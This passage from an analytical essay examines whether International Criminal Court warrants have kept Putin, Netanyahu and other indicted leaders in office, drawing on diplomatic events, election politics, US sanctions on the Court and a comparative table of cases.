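This protects a host much less than an exemption would. The judges would consider its excuse afterwards, in proceedings over its failure to cooperate, so Switzerland would have to let Putin leave before learning whether it had been entitled to. The duty to arrest him would remain in force throughout. A local court might also order the government to keep him in the country, as the High Court in Pretoria did while Bashir was in Johannesburg. Nor had anybody been planning a UN conference. The United States ran the main talks of 2025, so they would have failed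 the test wherever they took place.

Two well-informed observers disagreed about whether the decision helps diplomats. Goetschel thought it restricted Switzerland's room for manoeuvre. Bogush thought it was a lawful and even elegant way to let peace talks happen, though he worried that it might erode the travel restrictions on wanted leaders. They were comparing it with different starting points. The decision is more restrictive than the position of Switzerland's foreign minister, who had said the year before that the country could receive Putin for any peace talks, but slightly looser than the Court's rulings on Mongolia and Tajikistan.

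Miles Jackson, a legal scholar, broadly supports the outcome but not the judges' reasoning. In EJIL: Talk!'s *The ICC, Arrest Warrants, and Peace Negotiations* (2026), he calls the reasoning somewhat cursory and objects that the judges refer to obligations under the Charter without identifying any. This is a serious gap because a state can't judge whether a duty conflicts with making an arrest until it knows what the duty is. A general duty to promote peace doesn't obviously require anyone to let a particular suspect go home.

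Jackson proposes a firmer basis in Article 105 of the Charter, which gives representatives of member states the immunities they need for their work with the UN. Under a 1946 convention, these include protection from arrest while attending a conference convened by the UN and while travelling to and from it. Combined with the priority rule in Article 103, this would give the host a specific duty not to arrest Putin, which would outrank the warrant. The host could then know its obligations before he arrived. The protection would also extend to delegates who are not heads of state or government, such as a wanted defence minister, whom the judges' wording leaves out. It would still cover only UN conferences, so it would not have applied to the summits that Trump arranged.

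### Whether fear of prosecution drives the war

The Kremlin cares about the warrant. In 2023 Russia made it a crime to help international bodies it has not joined prosecute its officials, a threat aimed at anyone inside the state who might give evidence. EJIL: Talk!'s *Judicial Independence Under Threat* (2026) reports that a Moscow court convicted nine of the Court's officials in their absence in December 2025, in retaliation for the warrants. Putin has also given up trips he would probably have made. These actions show that he resents the warrant and takes care to avoid arrest, but they do not show that he keeps fighting because of it.

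The timing of the war counts against that stronger claim. Russia invaded in February 2022, and the first talks broke down that spring. In September, six months before the warrant, Putin called up 300,000 reservists and announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions, parts of which his army did not hold. These decisions made compromise hardest, since any settlement short of full Ukrainian withdrawal from the regions would now mean giving up what Russian law treated as Russian land. His aims were much the same in June 2024, when he asked for Ukraine to withdraw from all four regions and stop trying to join NATO.

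He also had reasons to believe he would gain by waiting. Through 2024 and 2025, Russian troops advanced slowly, while Ukraine ran short of soldiers and could not be sure of American help. A leader in that position has a reason to keep fighting even if he doesn't fear prison, whereas gambling for resurrection is a theory about leaders who expect to lose.

Krcmaric's broader argument could still partly hold. The Court opened its investigation a week after the invasion, and evidence that Russian troops had killed civilians in Bucha emerged a month later. Putin could have seen himself as a wanted man from then on, in which case his behavior would not necessarily have changed when the warrant was issued. But he has shown more concern about a death like Gaddafi's. In December 2011 he complained on television that the whole world had watched a bloodied Gaddafi being killed. If he fears the same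 end, holding on to power protects him from it whatever the Court does, and he might even prefer imprisonment in The Hague to being killed.

Removing the warrant would therefore probably not have ended the war sooner. The warrant might matter more if Russia's position collapsed and Putin had to choose between a humiliating peace and a dangerous escalation, because the difference between 4 points and 9 in the example above would then be relevant to that choice.

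### Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 Putin met Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific trade group APEC, and the three issued a short declaration. Its text is in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In the third point they call state consent and respect for the immunities of officials "of paramount importance", and agree that the Court and similar bodies "must not abuse their jurisdiction". Joint action seems to have been Trump's idea. Mediaite's *Trump Proposed US, Russia, and China Unite Against International Criminal Court* relays a *Financial Times* report that he had suggested it to Xi in May. The United States had already put sanctions on eleven of the Court's officials.

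The columnist Harold Meyerson (2026), in *What Trump, Xi, and Putin Really Agreed Upon*, reads the third point as a sign that all three men worry about warrants against themselves. That may be true of Putin, who already faces one, but longstanding national policy is a simpler explanation for Trump and Xi. The United States has objected to the Court's claim of jurisdiction over citizens of non-member states since 2002, under presidents of both parties, and China voted against the Rome Statute in 1998.

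The declaration is not binding and does not affect the warrant. It could slightly change Putin's options if he ever wanted to leave office. China is not a member of the court and has little reason to give way to Western pressure, and a public commitment of this kind makes it a more credible host. But the third point covers the immunities of "State officials", and the strongest of these, personal immunity, would end when Putin left office. The principle the three presidents endorsed therefore protects him best while he remains president.

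At the November summit they also discussed the war in Ukraine, then in its fifth year, according to Meduza's *Putin, Trump, and Xi warn International Criminal Court against ‘abusing its jurisdiction’* (2026). They agreed on a position on the Court but not on the war, which the declaration does not mention. In June, when G7 leaders in France were discussing a meeting between Trump, Zelensky and Putin, Bogush had seen little real prospect of a settlement.

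If the three governments wanted to do more than protest, they could propose a deferral under Article 16. They hold three of the five vetoes, so only Britain or France could veto it. Both are members of the Court and allies of Ukraine, and they would be unlikely to agree unless Zelensky asked them to. Macron's interest in a Geneva meeting suggests France might consider a deferral that lasted only for the talks. Lasting protection from the warrant in exchange for peace would be much harder to arrange, because Britain or France could refuse to renew the deferral once Russia had signed.

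## Israel since 2024: Benjamin Netanyahu

Benjamin Netanyahu can be voted out of office. Israelis elected a new parliament on 27 October 2026, and by early December a rival said he had the votes to replace him. The critics' argument therefore needs adjusting for Israel, where an elected prime minister can't simply refuse to leave but can prolong a war, hold a coalition together or put off a settlement to stay in office.

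### The request, the warrants and the appeals

The Court has jurisdiction over the war in Gaza because Palestine became a member in 2015, although Israel never joined. The prosecutor Fatou Bensouda opened an investigation in March 2021, and her successor, Karim Khan, took it over that summer. On 20 May 2024 Khan asked for warrants against Netanyahu, his defence minister Yoav Gallant, and three leaders of Hamas, the Palestinian group whose attack on 7 October 2023 had started the war.

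Three judges unanimously issued the warrants for the two Israelis on 21 November 2024. The judges kept the warrants themselves secret to protect witnesses, so Israelinfo's *Почти невыездной премьер*, a Russian-language article marking the second anniversary, summarises the charges from the Court's press release. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that both men were responsible for the war crime of using starvation as a method of warfare, for the crimes against humanity of murder, persecution and other inhumane acts, and for two attacks on civilians that they could have prevented. The charges cover 8 October 2023 to 20 May 2024. The judges rejected a charge of extermination, and Khan had not requested a genocide charge. Netanyahu denies the allegations.

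The same day, the judges issued a warrant for Mohammed Deif, Hamas's military commander. They closed his case after Hamas confirmed his death. Israel had already killed the other two Hamas leaders. Of the five men Khan named, only the two Israelis are still wanted.

Israel has fought the case mainly on jurisdiction. The Pre-Trial Chamber dismissed Israel's challenge as premature when it issued the warrants. In April 2025 the appeals judges ruled that the chamber should have dealt with the substance of the challenge, and sent the question back. Israel then asked the chamber to withdraw the warrants in the meantime, and the chamber refused in July. In December 2025 the appeals judges rejected Israel's separate argument that Khan should have notified it again before investigating a new war. The warrants were still in force in December 2026.

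### The war beside the warrants

| Date | War and ceasefires | The Court | Netanyahu at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Hamas attacks; Israel goes to war in Gaza | investigation already open | on trial for corruption since 2020 |
| 24–30 November 2023 | truce and exchange of hostages for prisoners | | |
| April 2024 | talks on a six-week truce | | a far-right minister threatens to bring down the government |
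| 20 May 2024 | | Khan requests warrants | |
| 21 November 2024 | | judges issue warrants | had dismissed Gallant 16 days earlier |
| 27 November 2024 | ceasefire with Hezbollah in Lebanon | | |
| 19 January 2025 | ceasefire in Gaza | | a far-right party leaves the government |
| 18 March 2025 | Israel resumes large-scale bombing | | the same party agrees to return |
| 10 October 2025 | ceasefire under Donald Trump's plan | | |
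| 30 November 2025 | | | asks for a pardon |

The warrants cannot explain the first thirteen months of the war, before the judges issued them. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 44,000 dead by then and about 67,000 by the ceasefire of October 2025, so roughly two thirds of those deaths came before the warrants.

But fear of prosecution could have started earlier. Netanyahu publicly denounced the prospect of warrants in April 2024, weeks before Khan's request. He may have known more than he said publicly. The Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Israeli intelligence had intercepted the communications of the Court's staff for nine years, but his office called the reports false. The dates rule out the warrants as a cause of decisions made before November 2024, but they don't rule out the investigation.

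Netanyahu agreed to a ceasefire in Lebanon six days after the judges issued the warrants, and to one in Gaza within two months, so a wanted leader can evidently stop fighting when it suits him. He resumed the war in March 2025, when nothing at the Court had changed, so the warrant does not explain either decision very well. Trump's return to the White House helps to explain the decision to stop, and his pressure on Israel was probably decisive in the October 2025 ceasefire. The resumption fits Netanyahu's domestic calendar better, because parliament had to pass a budget by 31 March or face an automatic election, and he needed far-right votes to pass it.

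None of this shows what he would have done without a warrant. He might have turned the January truce into a lasting peace, but anyone who argues that has to explain why the warrant affected his decision in March and not in January.

### Trial, coalition and war aims

Netanyahu has been on trial in Jerusalem since May 2020 on charges of bribery, fraud and breach of trust, which he denies. Bribery carries up to ten years in prison. A prime minister may stay in office until a final conviction, but the courts have required other ministers to resign once charged. Holding office also gives him reasons to postpone hearings. The judges cancelled his testimony on 18 March 2025, the day Israel resumed bombing Gaza.

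Prison is a realistic prospect for a former Israeli prime minister. Ehud Olmert, who left office in 2009, served 16 months for corruption. Goemans thought defeated democratic leaders could expect to live in peace, but Netanyahu could lose an election and go to prison for reasons unrelated to the war.

In November 2025 Netanyahu asked President Isaac Herzog for a pardon without admitting guilt. Yair Lapid, then leader of the opposition, said Herzog should grant one only if Netanyahu admitted guilt, expressed remorse and left politics at once. These terms were close to the bargain that critics of the Court want to keep available, in which a leader gives up office in return for safety. When asked the following month, Netanyahu said he would not quit politics for a pardon. Lapid had no power to make the deal, and Netanyahu may have hoped for a pardon without conditions, so his answer was not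 a true test of whether he would accept such a bargain. It does suggest that he values office for more than the protection it gives him.

Netanyahu's corruption trial has not always kept him in power. In June 2021, during the trial, parliament voted him out by 60 votes to 59, and he went into opposition. He returned as prime minister eighteen months later.

His coalition gave him a more immediate reason to keep fighting. It began with 64 of parliament's 120 seats, and 14 of those belonged to far-right lawmakers who opposed ending the war. A 2025 investigation in *The New York Times Magazine* reported that in April 2024 Netanyahu was ready to put a six-week truce to his cabinet, but dropped the plan when the finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, threatened to bring down the government. Netanyahu's office denied that he had prolonged the war for political reasons. If the report is right, he dropped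 the truce to avoid losing office, before the court's prosecutor had requested the warrants.

Netanyahu's trial and his coalition are hard to separate, because he needed the coalition to stay in office while on trial. Both predate the warrant. The warrant could still have made losing office worse for him, which would have made Smotrich's later threats more effective, but the effect would be small if office already mattered so much to him.

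Israel's war aims also explain much of why Netanyahu fought on. His government set out to destroy Hamas as a military and governing force and to free the hostages, and most Israelis supported the war at the start. Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief who sat in the war cabinet until June 2024, has never faced a warrant or a trial. According to The Straits Times' *Israel’s Eisenkot says ready for minority government to oust Netanyahu* (2026), he broadly shares Netanyahu's security outlook and has promised to keep trying to destroy Hamas's capabilities. A prime minister with nothing to fear from any court would probably have fought much of the same war. But Eisenkot was publicly calling for a hostage deal by January 2024, so the two might have disagreed about when to stop.

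### Why exile is beside the point

Israel has no duty to hand anyone over to the Court, and its main parties condemned the warrants, so Netanyahu can retire at home without seeking refuge abroad. Gallant, who is also wanted, remains free even though he no longer holds office. Netanyahu dismissed him before the judges issued the warrants, and Gallant left parliament in January 2025.

A warrant still restricts a retired prime minister, who can't safely visit any of the court's 125 member states. Netanyahu already faces this limit, but hosts have been more willing to make exceptions for a serving leader. France said in November 2024 that he had immunity as the leader of a non-member. Hungary, a member, received him with honours in April 2025, and the court's judges later found that it had breached its duty to arrest him. Both governments would have less reason to protect a private citizen.

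Retirement would also expose Netanyahu to other countries' courts, because his personal immunity would end. In EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026), the law professor Marc Weller notes that any state may try foreigners for grave war crimes and crimes against humanity. Netanyahu would therefore risk an arrest like Pinochet's even if the Court closed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader in Netanyahu's position values a quiet retirement in Israel at 70, prison there at 20 and a cell in The Hague at 10. A 25 percent chance of prison at home lowers the value of retirement to 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 20 = 57.5, a loss of 12.5 points. If the warrant takes away 5 points through lost travel and carries a 1 percent chance of ending up in The Hague, retirement is worth 0.99 × 65 + 0.01 × 10, or about 64.5, a loss of about 5.5. He would bear part of that loss in office too, so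 the warrant gives him less reason to stay than this figure suggests. A leader who longed to travel, or who doubted that his countrymen would protect him, would count the warrant as a larger loss. But it would matter more than the trial only if he thought a conviction at home very unlikely.

In July 2026 Netanyahu made light of the risk of arrest, telling the Fox News host Sean Hannity that he had special forces protection when he travelled, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu brushes off fears of ICC arrest during overseas travel*. Such bravado is poor evidence of what he thinks in private, and Israeli press reports have described his aircraft taking longer routes to avoid the airspace of some ICC member states.

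### Voters and the election of 2026

A warrant could also help a leader stay in office by rallying voters against foreign judges, as Kenyatta and Ruto managed in Kenya. Some early polling seemed to show this in Israel. In a Channel 12 poll nine days after Khan's request, 36 percent of respondents preferred Netanyahu as prime minister and 30 percent preferred Benny Gantz, his main rival. It was Netanyahu's first lead over Gantz on that question in a year.

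This is weak evidence. Israeli media polls usually interview about 500 people, which gives a six-point lead a margin of error of about seven points. Gantz had also just threatened to quit the war cabinet, which may have cost him support among voters who wanted unity. Netanyahu's ratings had been recovering for weeks.

Polls taken after November 2024 make it hard to isolate the warrant's effect because they also measure the reaction to the ceasefire in Lebanon, which came within a week. An experiment would ordinarily tell a random half of its respondents about the warrant and compare the two halves, but almost every Israeli already knew about it. Researchers could instead test how people respond to different wording, for example by stressing the charges or the foreign judges, but that would not show how many votes the warrant had won Netanyahu.

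There is also reason to expect that any rally behind Netanyahu was small. Lapid, Gantz and Herzog all condemned the warrants, so voters angry at the Court did not need to choose Netanyahu to show it.

By 2026 Netanyahu's opponents were presenting his standing abroad as a liability. The New Indian Express' *Eisenkot warns of Israel crisis as he starts to form government* (2026) reports that both Eisenkot and Herzog acknowledged Israel's growing isolation under Netanyahu. Netanyahu's party, Likud, has fallen from the 32 seats it won in 2022 to 27, and his bloc has lost its majority. Arab-Israeli parties had their best results ever, which The Straits Times attributes to anger at Netanyahu. If the warrant did rally Israelis behind him, the effect was too small or too brief to preserve his majority.

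After the election, 67 lawmakers backed Eisenkot to form a government, according to i24NEWS's *Netanyahu calls for unity government as Eisenkot nears coalition mandate* (2026). He had difficulty holding them together. On 6 December he told Herzog that he would ask parliament within a week to approve a minority government, which needs only more votes in favour than against. He was relying on Arab parties to vote for it or abstain. Netanyahu was still prime minister pending that vote, and Likud was urging lawmakers to reject the new government.

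Two days earlier, Netanyahu had made a last offer. According to The New Indian Express' *Eisenkot promises new Israel government next week, rejecting Netanyahu* (2026), he proposed a unity government in which the two would rotate as prime minister, with Eisenkot going first. He also offered to freeze his judicial reforms and set up a state inquiry into the failures before 7 October. Eisenkot's party turned him down.

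The offer is informative about his motives. Under rules that parliament adopted in 2020, the "alternate" prime minister in a rotation may serve while on trial, as a prime minister may, so he would have kept his protection under Israeli law. It is much less clear that an alternate has a serving prime minister's personal immunity abroad. He was willing to give up temporarily the post that best protects him from foreign arrest for one that protected him at home. A wish to return to power would explain the offer just as well.

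*Two years after the ICC warrant, Israel’s road back to international respect* (2026), an opinion piece in Middle East Monitor, proposes a fair trial for Netanyahu. A genuine Israeli prosecution for the conduct covered by the warrant could oblige the Court to leave the case to Israel. His corruption trial would not count, and neither would an inquiry into how Hamas was able to attack.

### The effort to disable the Court

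Netanyahu's strongest protection abroad has come from Washington. Trump signed an order in February 2025 that allowed sanctions on the Court's officials, and Khan was the first target. By the autumn of 2026 the United States had sanctioned more than a dozen judges and prosecutors. *US sanctions imposed on ICC president and senior lawyer* (Massoud, 2026) reported that August that the Court's president was among them. Three judges are suing to overturn the sanctions against them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

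US sanctions freeze court officials' assets and cut them off from American banks and companies. They make judges' lives harder, but they do not withdraw a warrant or release member states from their duty to arrest. They affect the chance of arrest by influencing the host government. When Charles Taylor was in Nigeria, Washington pressed Nigeria to hand him over. In Netanyahu's case it presses governments not to make the arrest, and one that did would have to expect retaliation.

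If each visit to a member state carried a 2 percent risk of arrest, ten visits would carry an 18 percent risk. If American threats halved the risk per visit, the total would fall to just under 10 percent. A leader who stays away from member states faces almost no risk in either case. The sanctions therefore give him more freedom to travel, but hardly change a careful leader's chance of ending up in The Hague.

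Khan's departure changed the chance of arrest even less. He stepped aside in May 2025 during an investigation into allegations that he had sexually abused a female subordinate, which he denies. On 24 July 2026, 82 of the 125 member states voted to remove him (Xinhua, *ICC Prosecutor Karim Khan removed from office over alleged sexual misconduct*, 2026). Netanyahu accused Khan of using the warrant as a "political shield" against the allegations (Moore, *Netanyahu says his arrest warrant is a 'political shield'*, 2026). The complaint did reach Khan's office shortly before he requested the warrant. But he had asked a panel of outside experts to review the evidence that January, and the judges decided that it was sufficient.

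Only judges can withdraw the warrants (ABC News, *The ICC looks ahead after the ouster of its chief prosecutor*, 2026), and Khan's two deputies are running the prosecutor's office until member states choose a successor. The successor could matter in the long run, because the Rome Statute lets a prosecutor withdraw charges before the hearing that confirms them, and a new one might decide that the case was weak or not worth pursuing. A wanted leader can hope for that but can't count on it.

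On 9 October 2026 the United States put the Court itself on its sanctions list. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said either the Court would end its threats "or we will end the ICC". American businesses have six months to cut ties with the Court, and the full measures take effect on 7 April 2027 (Quell 2026, *‘Piece by piece’*).

This is a far more serious threat than the sanctions on individuals. A Court official estimated that, at the start of 2025, more than 90 percent of the Court's work depended directly or indirectly on American companies, according to Asser Institute's *[Explainer] US sanctions against the ICC* (2026). The Court has since reduced that dependence, but European firms may also drop it for fear of American penalties. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) wants the European Commission to apply the EU's Blocking Statute, which forbids European companies to comply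 with certain foreign sanctions.

A member state could still detain Netanyahu after April. The next stage might fail if the Court could not pay staff, store evidence or bring witnesses to The Hague. Governments would be less willing to arrest a powerful country's ally for a trial that might never happen. But warrants do not expire, and a later American president could lift the sanctions. At 77, Netanyahu may face that risk for fewer years than a wanted ruler of fifty would.

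If leaders stayed in office mainly because they feared prosecution by the Court, the campaign against it should make them more willing to leave. But Netanyahu fought to keep his post in the two months after the October sanctions, when the Court was weaker than at any time since he became a suspect. That fits the domestic explanations better, although two months is a short period and the sanctions could still fail.

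A compromise with Washington could strengthen the incentive to stay in office. The United States wants the Court to try only citizens of member states, which would put Netanyahu outside its jurisdiction. Member states are unlikely to agree on reforms soon, but several diplomats told Reuters privately that the Court's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-members could be "clarified". If that meant exempting them while they held office, as the planned tribunal for Ukraine will do, wanted leaders would have a new reason to stay. Netanyahu would lose the exemption as soon as parliament replaced him.

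## What separates leaders who fought on from those who settled or left

Some leaders have made peace, left office on time or travelled to The Hague while facing international charges, contrary to what critics predict. Others have refused to leave office when no court had yet charged them.

### Leaders who do not fit the argument

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999 to stop President Slobodan Milošević's campaign against Kosovo's Albanians. On 27 May the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia announced charges against him. A week later he accepted peace terms brought by Finnish and Russian envoys, and his troops left Kosovo in June. Ten weeks of bombing and Russia's support for the terms explain his decision better than the charges do. But the charges did not stop him from settling, because the terms left him in power, as South Sudan's independence did for Bashir.

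Critics have a better case over what Milošević did next. His term ran until July 2001 and the constitution barred another. In July 2000 his allies in parliament changed it so that he could run again, and he called an early election. He may have been trying to stay out of The Hague. But he had also got around a term limit in 1997, two years before the charges, by moving from the Serbian presidency to the Yugoslav one. He lost the election of September 2000 and conceded on 6 October, the day after crowds stormed the parliament. His successor, Vojislav Koštunica, opposed a handover, but Serbia's government sent him to The Hague in June 2001, the day before a conference of foreign donors. Milošević died there in 2006, before a verdict.

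Uhuru Kenyatta was Kenya's deputy prime minister in March 2011, when the Court's judges summoned him over the violence that followed the 2007 election. Unlike a warrant, a summons leaves the suspect free as long as he cooperates. He won the presidency in March 2013 with the case pending. In October 2014 he temporarily handed his powers to his deputy and went to The Hague, where, according to *High-profile targets of ICC arrest warrants*, he became the first sitting head of state to appear before the Court. The prosecutor dropped the case that December. Apaza, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *Symposium on Prosecuting “Heads of State” for International Crimes*, attribute its collapse to insufficient evidence and the Kenyan government's failure to help obtain it. Kenyatta therefore had something to gain from holding office while he was a suspect, though he had already run for president in 2002.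 He left in 2022, at the end of his second term.

Rodrigo Duterte's six-year term in the Philippines ended in June 2022, and the constitution allowed only one. The Court's judges had authorised an investigation of his "war on drugs" the previous September, but the prosecutor had paused it at the Philippine government's request. Ochoa notes that the prosecutor asked to resume it the month Duterte left office. In July 2021 Duterte had said he might run for vice-president because the post carried immunity, but he dropped the idea that October. His daughter Sara ran instead, in alliance with Ferdinand Marcos Jr., who won the presidency and at first refused to work with the Court. The alliance broke down in 2024. In March 2025 Duterte was in Hong Kong, which as part of China is outside the Court's jurisdiction. He flew home even though he had heard of a possible warrant, and police arrested him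 at the airport.

Laurent Gbagbo of Ivory Coast lost a presidential election to Alassane Ouattara in November 2010 and refused to leave office. African mediators offered him a safe exit, and American officials said they would consider letting him move to the United States, which is not a member of the Court. He stayed, and about 3,000 people died before Ouattara's forces captured him on 11 April 2011. The Court issued his warrant that November, seven months after his capture. Krcmaric could reply that Gbagbo already feared prosecution, since the prosecutor had publicly warned in December 2010 that he would pursue anyone who organised violence. But Ivory Coast's constitutional court had also ruled that Gbagbo won the election. The Court acquitted him in 2019, and he went home two years later.

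Two leaders of Kosovo resigned to face charges, which critics say rulers never do. Ramush Haradinaj resigned as prime minister in March 2005 when the Yugoslavia tribunal charged him, and flew to The Hague the next day. Hashim Thaçi resigned as president in November 2020, when a special Kosovo court in The Hague confirmed charges against him. If that court counts as international, Thaçi's case makes Krcmaric's observation that no head of state had surrendered voluntarily to an international tribunal out of date. Kosovo relied on American and European protection, and neither man was fighting a war, so defying the courts would have hurt the country they had fought to create.

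### Serving leaders under public warrants

By December 2026 the Court had announced warrants for five serving national leaders: Bashir, Gaddafi, Putin, Netanyahu and Haibatullah Akhundzada, the supreme leader of the Taliban, who have ruled Afghanistan since August 2021. Longer lists include warrants from other courts. *Putin, Netanyahu and the others* counted ten wanted heads of state in early 2025, including Bashar al-Assad, wanted by French judges, and François Bozizé, wanted by a special court in the Central African Republic.

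The prosecutor asked for Akhundzada's warrant in January 2025, and the judges issued it that July. They suspect him and the Taliban's chief justice of persecuting women, girls and people who support them. In October 2026, the Court also gave details of warrants for two education ministers (AFP, *ICC gives more details about arrest warrants for Taliban ministers*, 2026). Akhundzada lives in Kandahar and almost never appears in public, so the travel restrictions that annoy Putin barely affect him. No armed rival is close to overthrowing the Taliban, and nobody has offered him exile. He would presumably still be in power without the warrant.

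Other leaders may be under secret warrants. Parliamentarians for Global Action records that the prosecutor opened an investigation in March 2026 into deportations from Belarus, focusing on acts approved at the highest levels of its government. In Myanmar, the prosecutor asked for a warrant against the army chief, Min Aung Hlaing, in November 2024. No warrant was public two years later, when the Burmese broadcaster DVB (2026) reported that international lawyers still wanted one.

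### The leaders compared

| Leader and date of charge | Risk of losing power then | Danger at home after leaving | Possible refuge | Who could lift or pause the charge | What the leader did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaddafi, June 2011 | high | probably death | Zimbabwe | Security Council, whose Western members were at war with him | fought on until rebels killed him |
| Bashir, March 2009 | low | low under a loyal successor, otherwise high | Saudi Arabia, Egypt | Security Council, whose Western members wanted concessions | let the South go, stayed until a coup in 2019 |
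| Putin, March 2023 | low | low if he retires on his own terms, high after a coup | Russia itself, China | Security Council, where Britain and France have vetoes | still in office and at war |
| Netanyahu, November 2024 | moderate | prison for corruption | Israel itself | Security Council, or the judges if Israel wins on jurisdiction | agreed to ceasefires, resumed the war once, lost his majority |
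| Akhundzada, July 2025 | low | high if the Taliban fall | none needed so far | Security Council | still in power |
| Milošević, May 1999 | moderate | prison | Russia, though every UN member had to cooperate with the tribunal | Security Council, or the prosecutor with a judge's permission | accepted terms on Kosovo, lost an election |
| Kenyatta, March 2011 | not yet president | low | Kenya itself | Security Council, which declined; the prosecutor, who withdrew | won an election, appeared in court, left on time |
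| Duterte, March 2025 | already out of office | low until his alliance with Marcos broke | China | Security Council | had left on time in 2022 |
| Gbagbo, November 2011 | already a prisoner | high | United States | Security Council | had refused exile and fought until his capture |

None of the nine went into exile, although most had somewhere to go. The Security Council could have paused any of the Court's cases but paused none, so that power doesn't separate them either. The clearest difference is how their time in office could end. Kenyatta and Duterte reached a term limit and accepted it. Milošević and Netanyahu faced elections they could lose. Gaddafi, Bashir, Putin and Akhundzada ran systems in which nobody could vote them out, and all four stayed. Gbagbo lost an election and fought rather than accept the result, so elections don't explain every case.

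Krcmaric's theory implies that prosecution matters most to rulers in danger at home, because they need exile. Prorok expects it to matter most to leaders who could otherwise retire safely at home. Krcmaric's prediction seems to fit the cases better, since Gaddafi and Gbagbo were in grave danger at home and fought to the end, while Kenyatta and Duterte had less to fear and left on time. But a ruler whose enemies would kill him has reason to hold on whether or not any court exists, so the same pattern would appear even if courts had no effect.

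Leaders who seem to have changed their plans because of a court are more useful cases. Bashir reportedly gave up the idea of retiring to a villa in Khartoum, and Duterte considered running for vice-president. Both worried about their safety at home after leaving office, and neither was looking for a country to take him in. Prorok's explanation fits them better, provided that Bashir trusted his intended successor to protect him from everyone except the Court. The only sign that a leader felt unable to go into exile is Gaddafi's reported remark, made when the war was nearly over, that no country would accept him.

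Prorok's prediction therefore fits slightly better, but not by enough to settle the matter. Her data cover civil wars, and Duterte was not fighting one. He also gave up the idea within three months, which suggests he thought the risk was small or expected his daughter's alliance to protect him. After what happened to him, the next president in his position may be less willing to rely on an alliance.

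### The selection problem

Courts do not charge leaders at random, so it is risky to draw conclusions from a list of famous cases. A ruler who gives up quickly seldom faces a warrant, because the killing stops early and prosecutors turn to other cases. Ben Ali of Tunisia and Compaoré of Burkina Faso both left quickly, and the Court charged neither. The Court needs months or years to build a case, so the leaders it charges while in office are disproportionately those who would have stayed anyway.

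Suppose 100 rulers face uprisings. Fifty have weak armies, and all fifty leave within a year. The other fifty are entrenched, and only a tenth of them leave each year. After one year, 55 rulers have left and 45 remain, all of them entrenched. If the Court then issues warrants for all 45, about one in ten will leave the next year. Anyone comparing the two years would conclude that warrants had cut the rate of departure from 55 percent to 10 percent, even though in this example they changed nothing.

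Courts also charge leaders who are already losing. The Security Council referred Libya to the court when several Council members were turning against Gaddafi, and the judges issued a warrant for him during a war he might not survive. A leader in that position may well fight on anyway, as Gbagbo did before he was charged, but people will attribute the decision to the warrant if there is one.

Selection also affects who is tried. Apaza and colleagues observe that in many cases accountability came only after leaders had become politically expendable. In *Thinking about the death of the ICC and what comes next*, the law professor Mark Drumbl says that the Court has succeeded mainly against failed rebels in weak states, and that warrants for powerful leaders have been unsuccessful. By November 2026, *International Criminal Court case tracker* listed 77 defendants, of whom 33 were at large and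 15 had convictions. (It counts Bemba twice, and some of the 33 may be dead.) De Souza Dias and Akande note that the prosecutor's office openly considers security and the chance of a successful prosecution when choosing cases. That should lead it to pursue suspects whom somebody is willing to arrest, although in recent years it has also sought warrants for leaders whom nobody is willing to arrest.

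If prosecutors prefer suspects who are about to fall, charged leaders will lose power sooner than others, and comparing the two groups would understate any tendency of warrants to keep rulers in office. The bias runs the other way if the charged leaders were already entrenched, so the net bias depends on the mix of cases. Three of the five serving leaders with public warrants, Bashir, Putin and Akhundzada, were entrenched when the judges named them, so a comparison based on these five probably overstates the effect.

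Min Aung Hlaing was about as entrenched as they were, and he also stayed in power, although no public warrant names him. He is now Myanmar's president. The comparison is rough because he knows that the ICC prosecutor has asked for a warrant against him. AFP's *'Fuelling hatred': Myanmar genocide ruling spotlights general turned president* (2026) reports that the International Court of Justice, which judges disputes between states, mentioned him repeatedly when it ruled on 19 November that Myanmar had committed genocide.

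Rulers may still be right to fear leaving office. In an interview for Baradhan's *'Accountability Is Deferred Rather Than Delivered'*, the conflict-resolution scholar Johannes Langer named Milošević, the Bosnian Serb leaders Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić, and Charles Taylor as men who went on trial only after losing power. A ruler can learn from these cases that office protects him, but they are a poor guide to how many rulers act on that lesson.

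### Whether anyone has traded a charge for an exit

No court appears ever to have suspended a charge against a national leader in return for his leaving office. The Security Council has invoked Article 16 twice, in 2002 and 2003, to shield peacekeepers from countries outside the Court. In November 2013 a proposal to pause the Kenyan cases for a year received seven of the nine votes it needed, with eight members abstaining. Kenya wanted the pause so that Kenyatta could go on governing, and the African Union's request to pause Bashir's case did not include his departure either.

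The closest example of such a bargain is the exile of Charles Taylor, Liberia's president. The Special Court for Sierra Leone made its charges against him public in June 2003, while he was attending peace talks in Ghana. Ghana let him fly home. He resigned in August, with rebels besieging his capital, and moved to Nigeria. The court never suspended its case, and Nigeria handed him over in 2006.

Prosecutors have refused smaller concessions. According to *Arrest Warrants and Peace Processes* (Gaeta, 2026), the Court's prosecutor insisted on keeping the warrants for Joseph Kony and his commanders in force during the peace negotiations. In December 2025, The Jerusalem Post reported that the two deputy prosecutors also insisted on keeping the warrants for Putin and five other Russians in force despite a possible amnesty.

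Colombia has offered armed groups, though not a president, both demanding and generous versions of this trade. Under the 2016 peace agreement, leaders of the FARC guerrillas gave up their weapons and could avoid prison if they confessed to a special tribunal. The Court's prosecutor accepted the arrangement and opened no investigation. Under President Gustavo Petro, the government instead suspended domestic arrest warrants for more than 200 people to keep armed groups negotiating. Langer says that many of them went back to crime and that the state has lost track of them. He thinks the difference is that the FARC had to tell the truth and disarm, while the others had to do little in return. It may also matter that the FARC had already decided to stop fighting.

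### What mediators want

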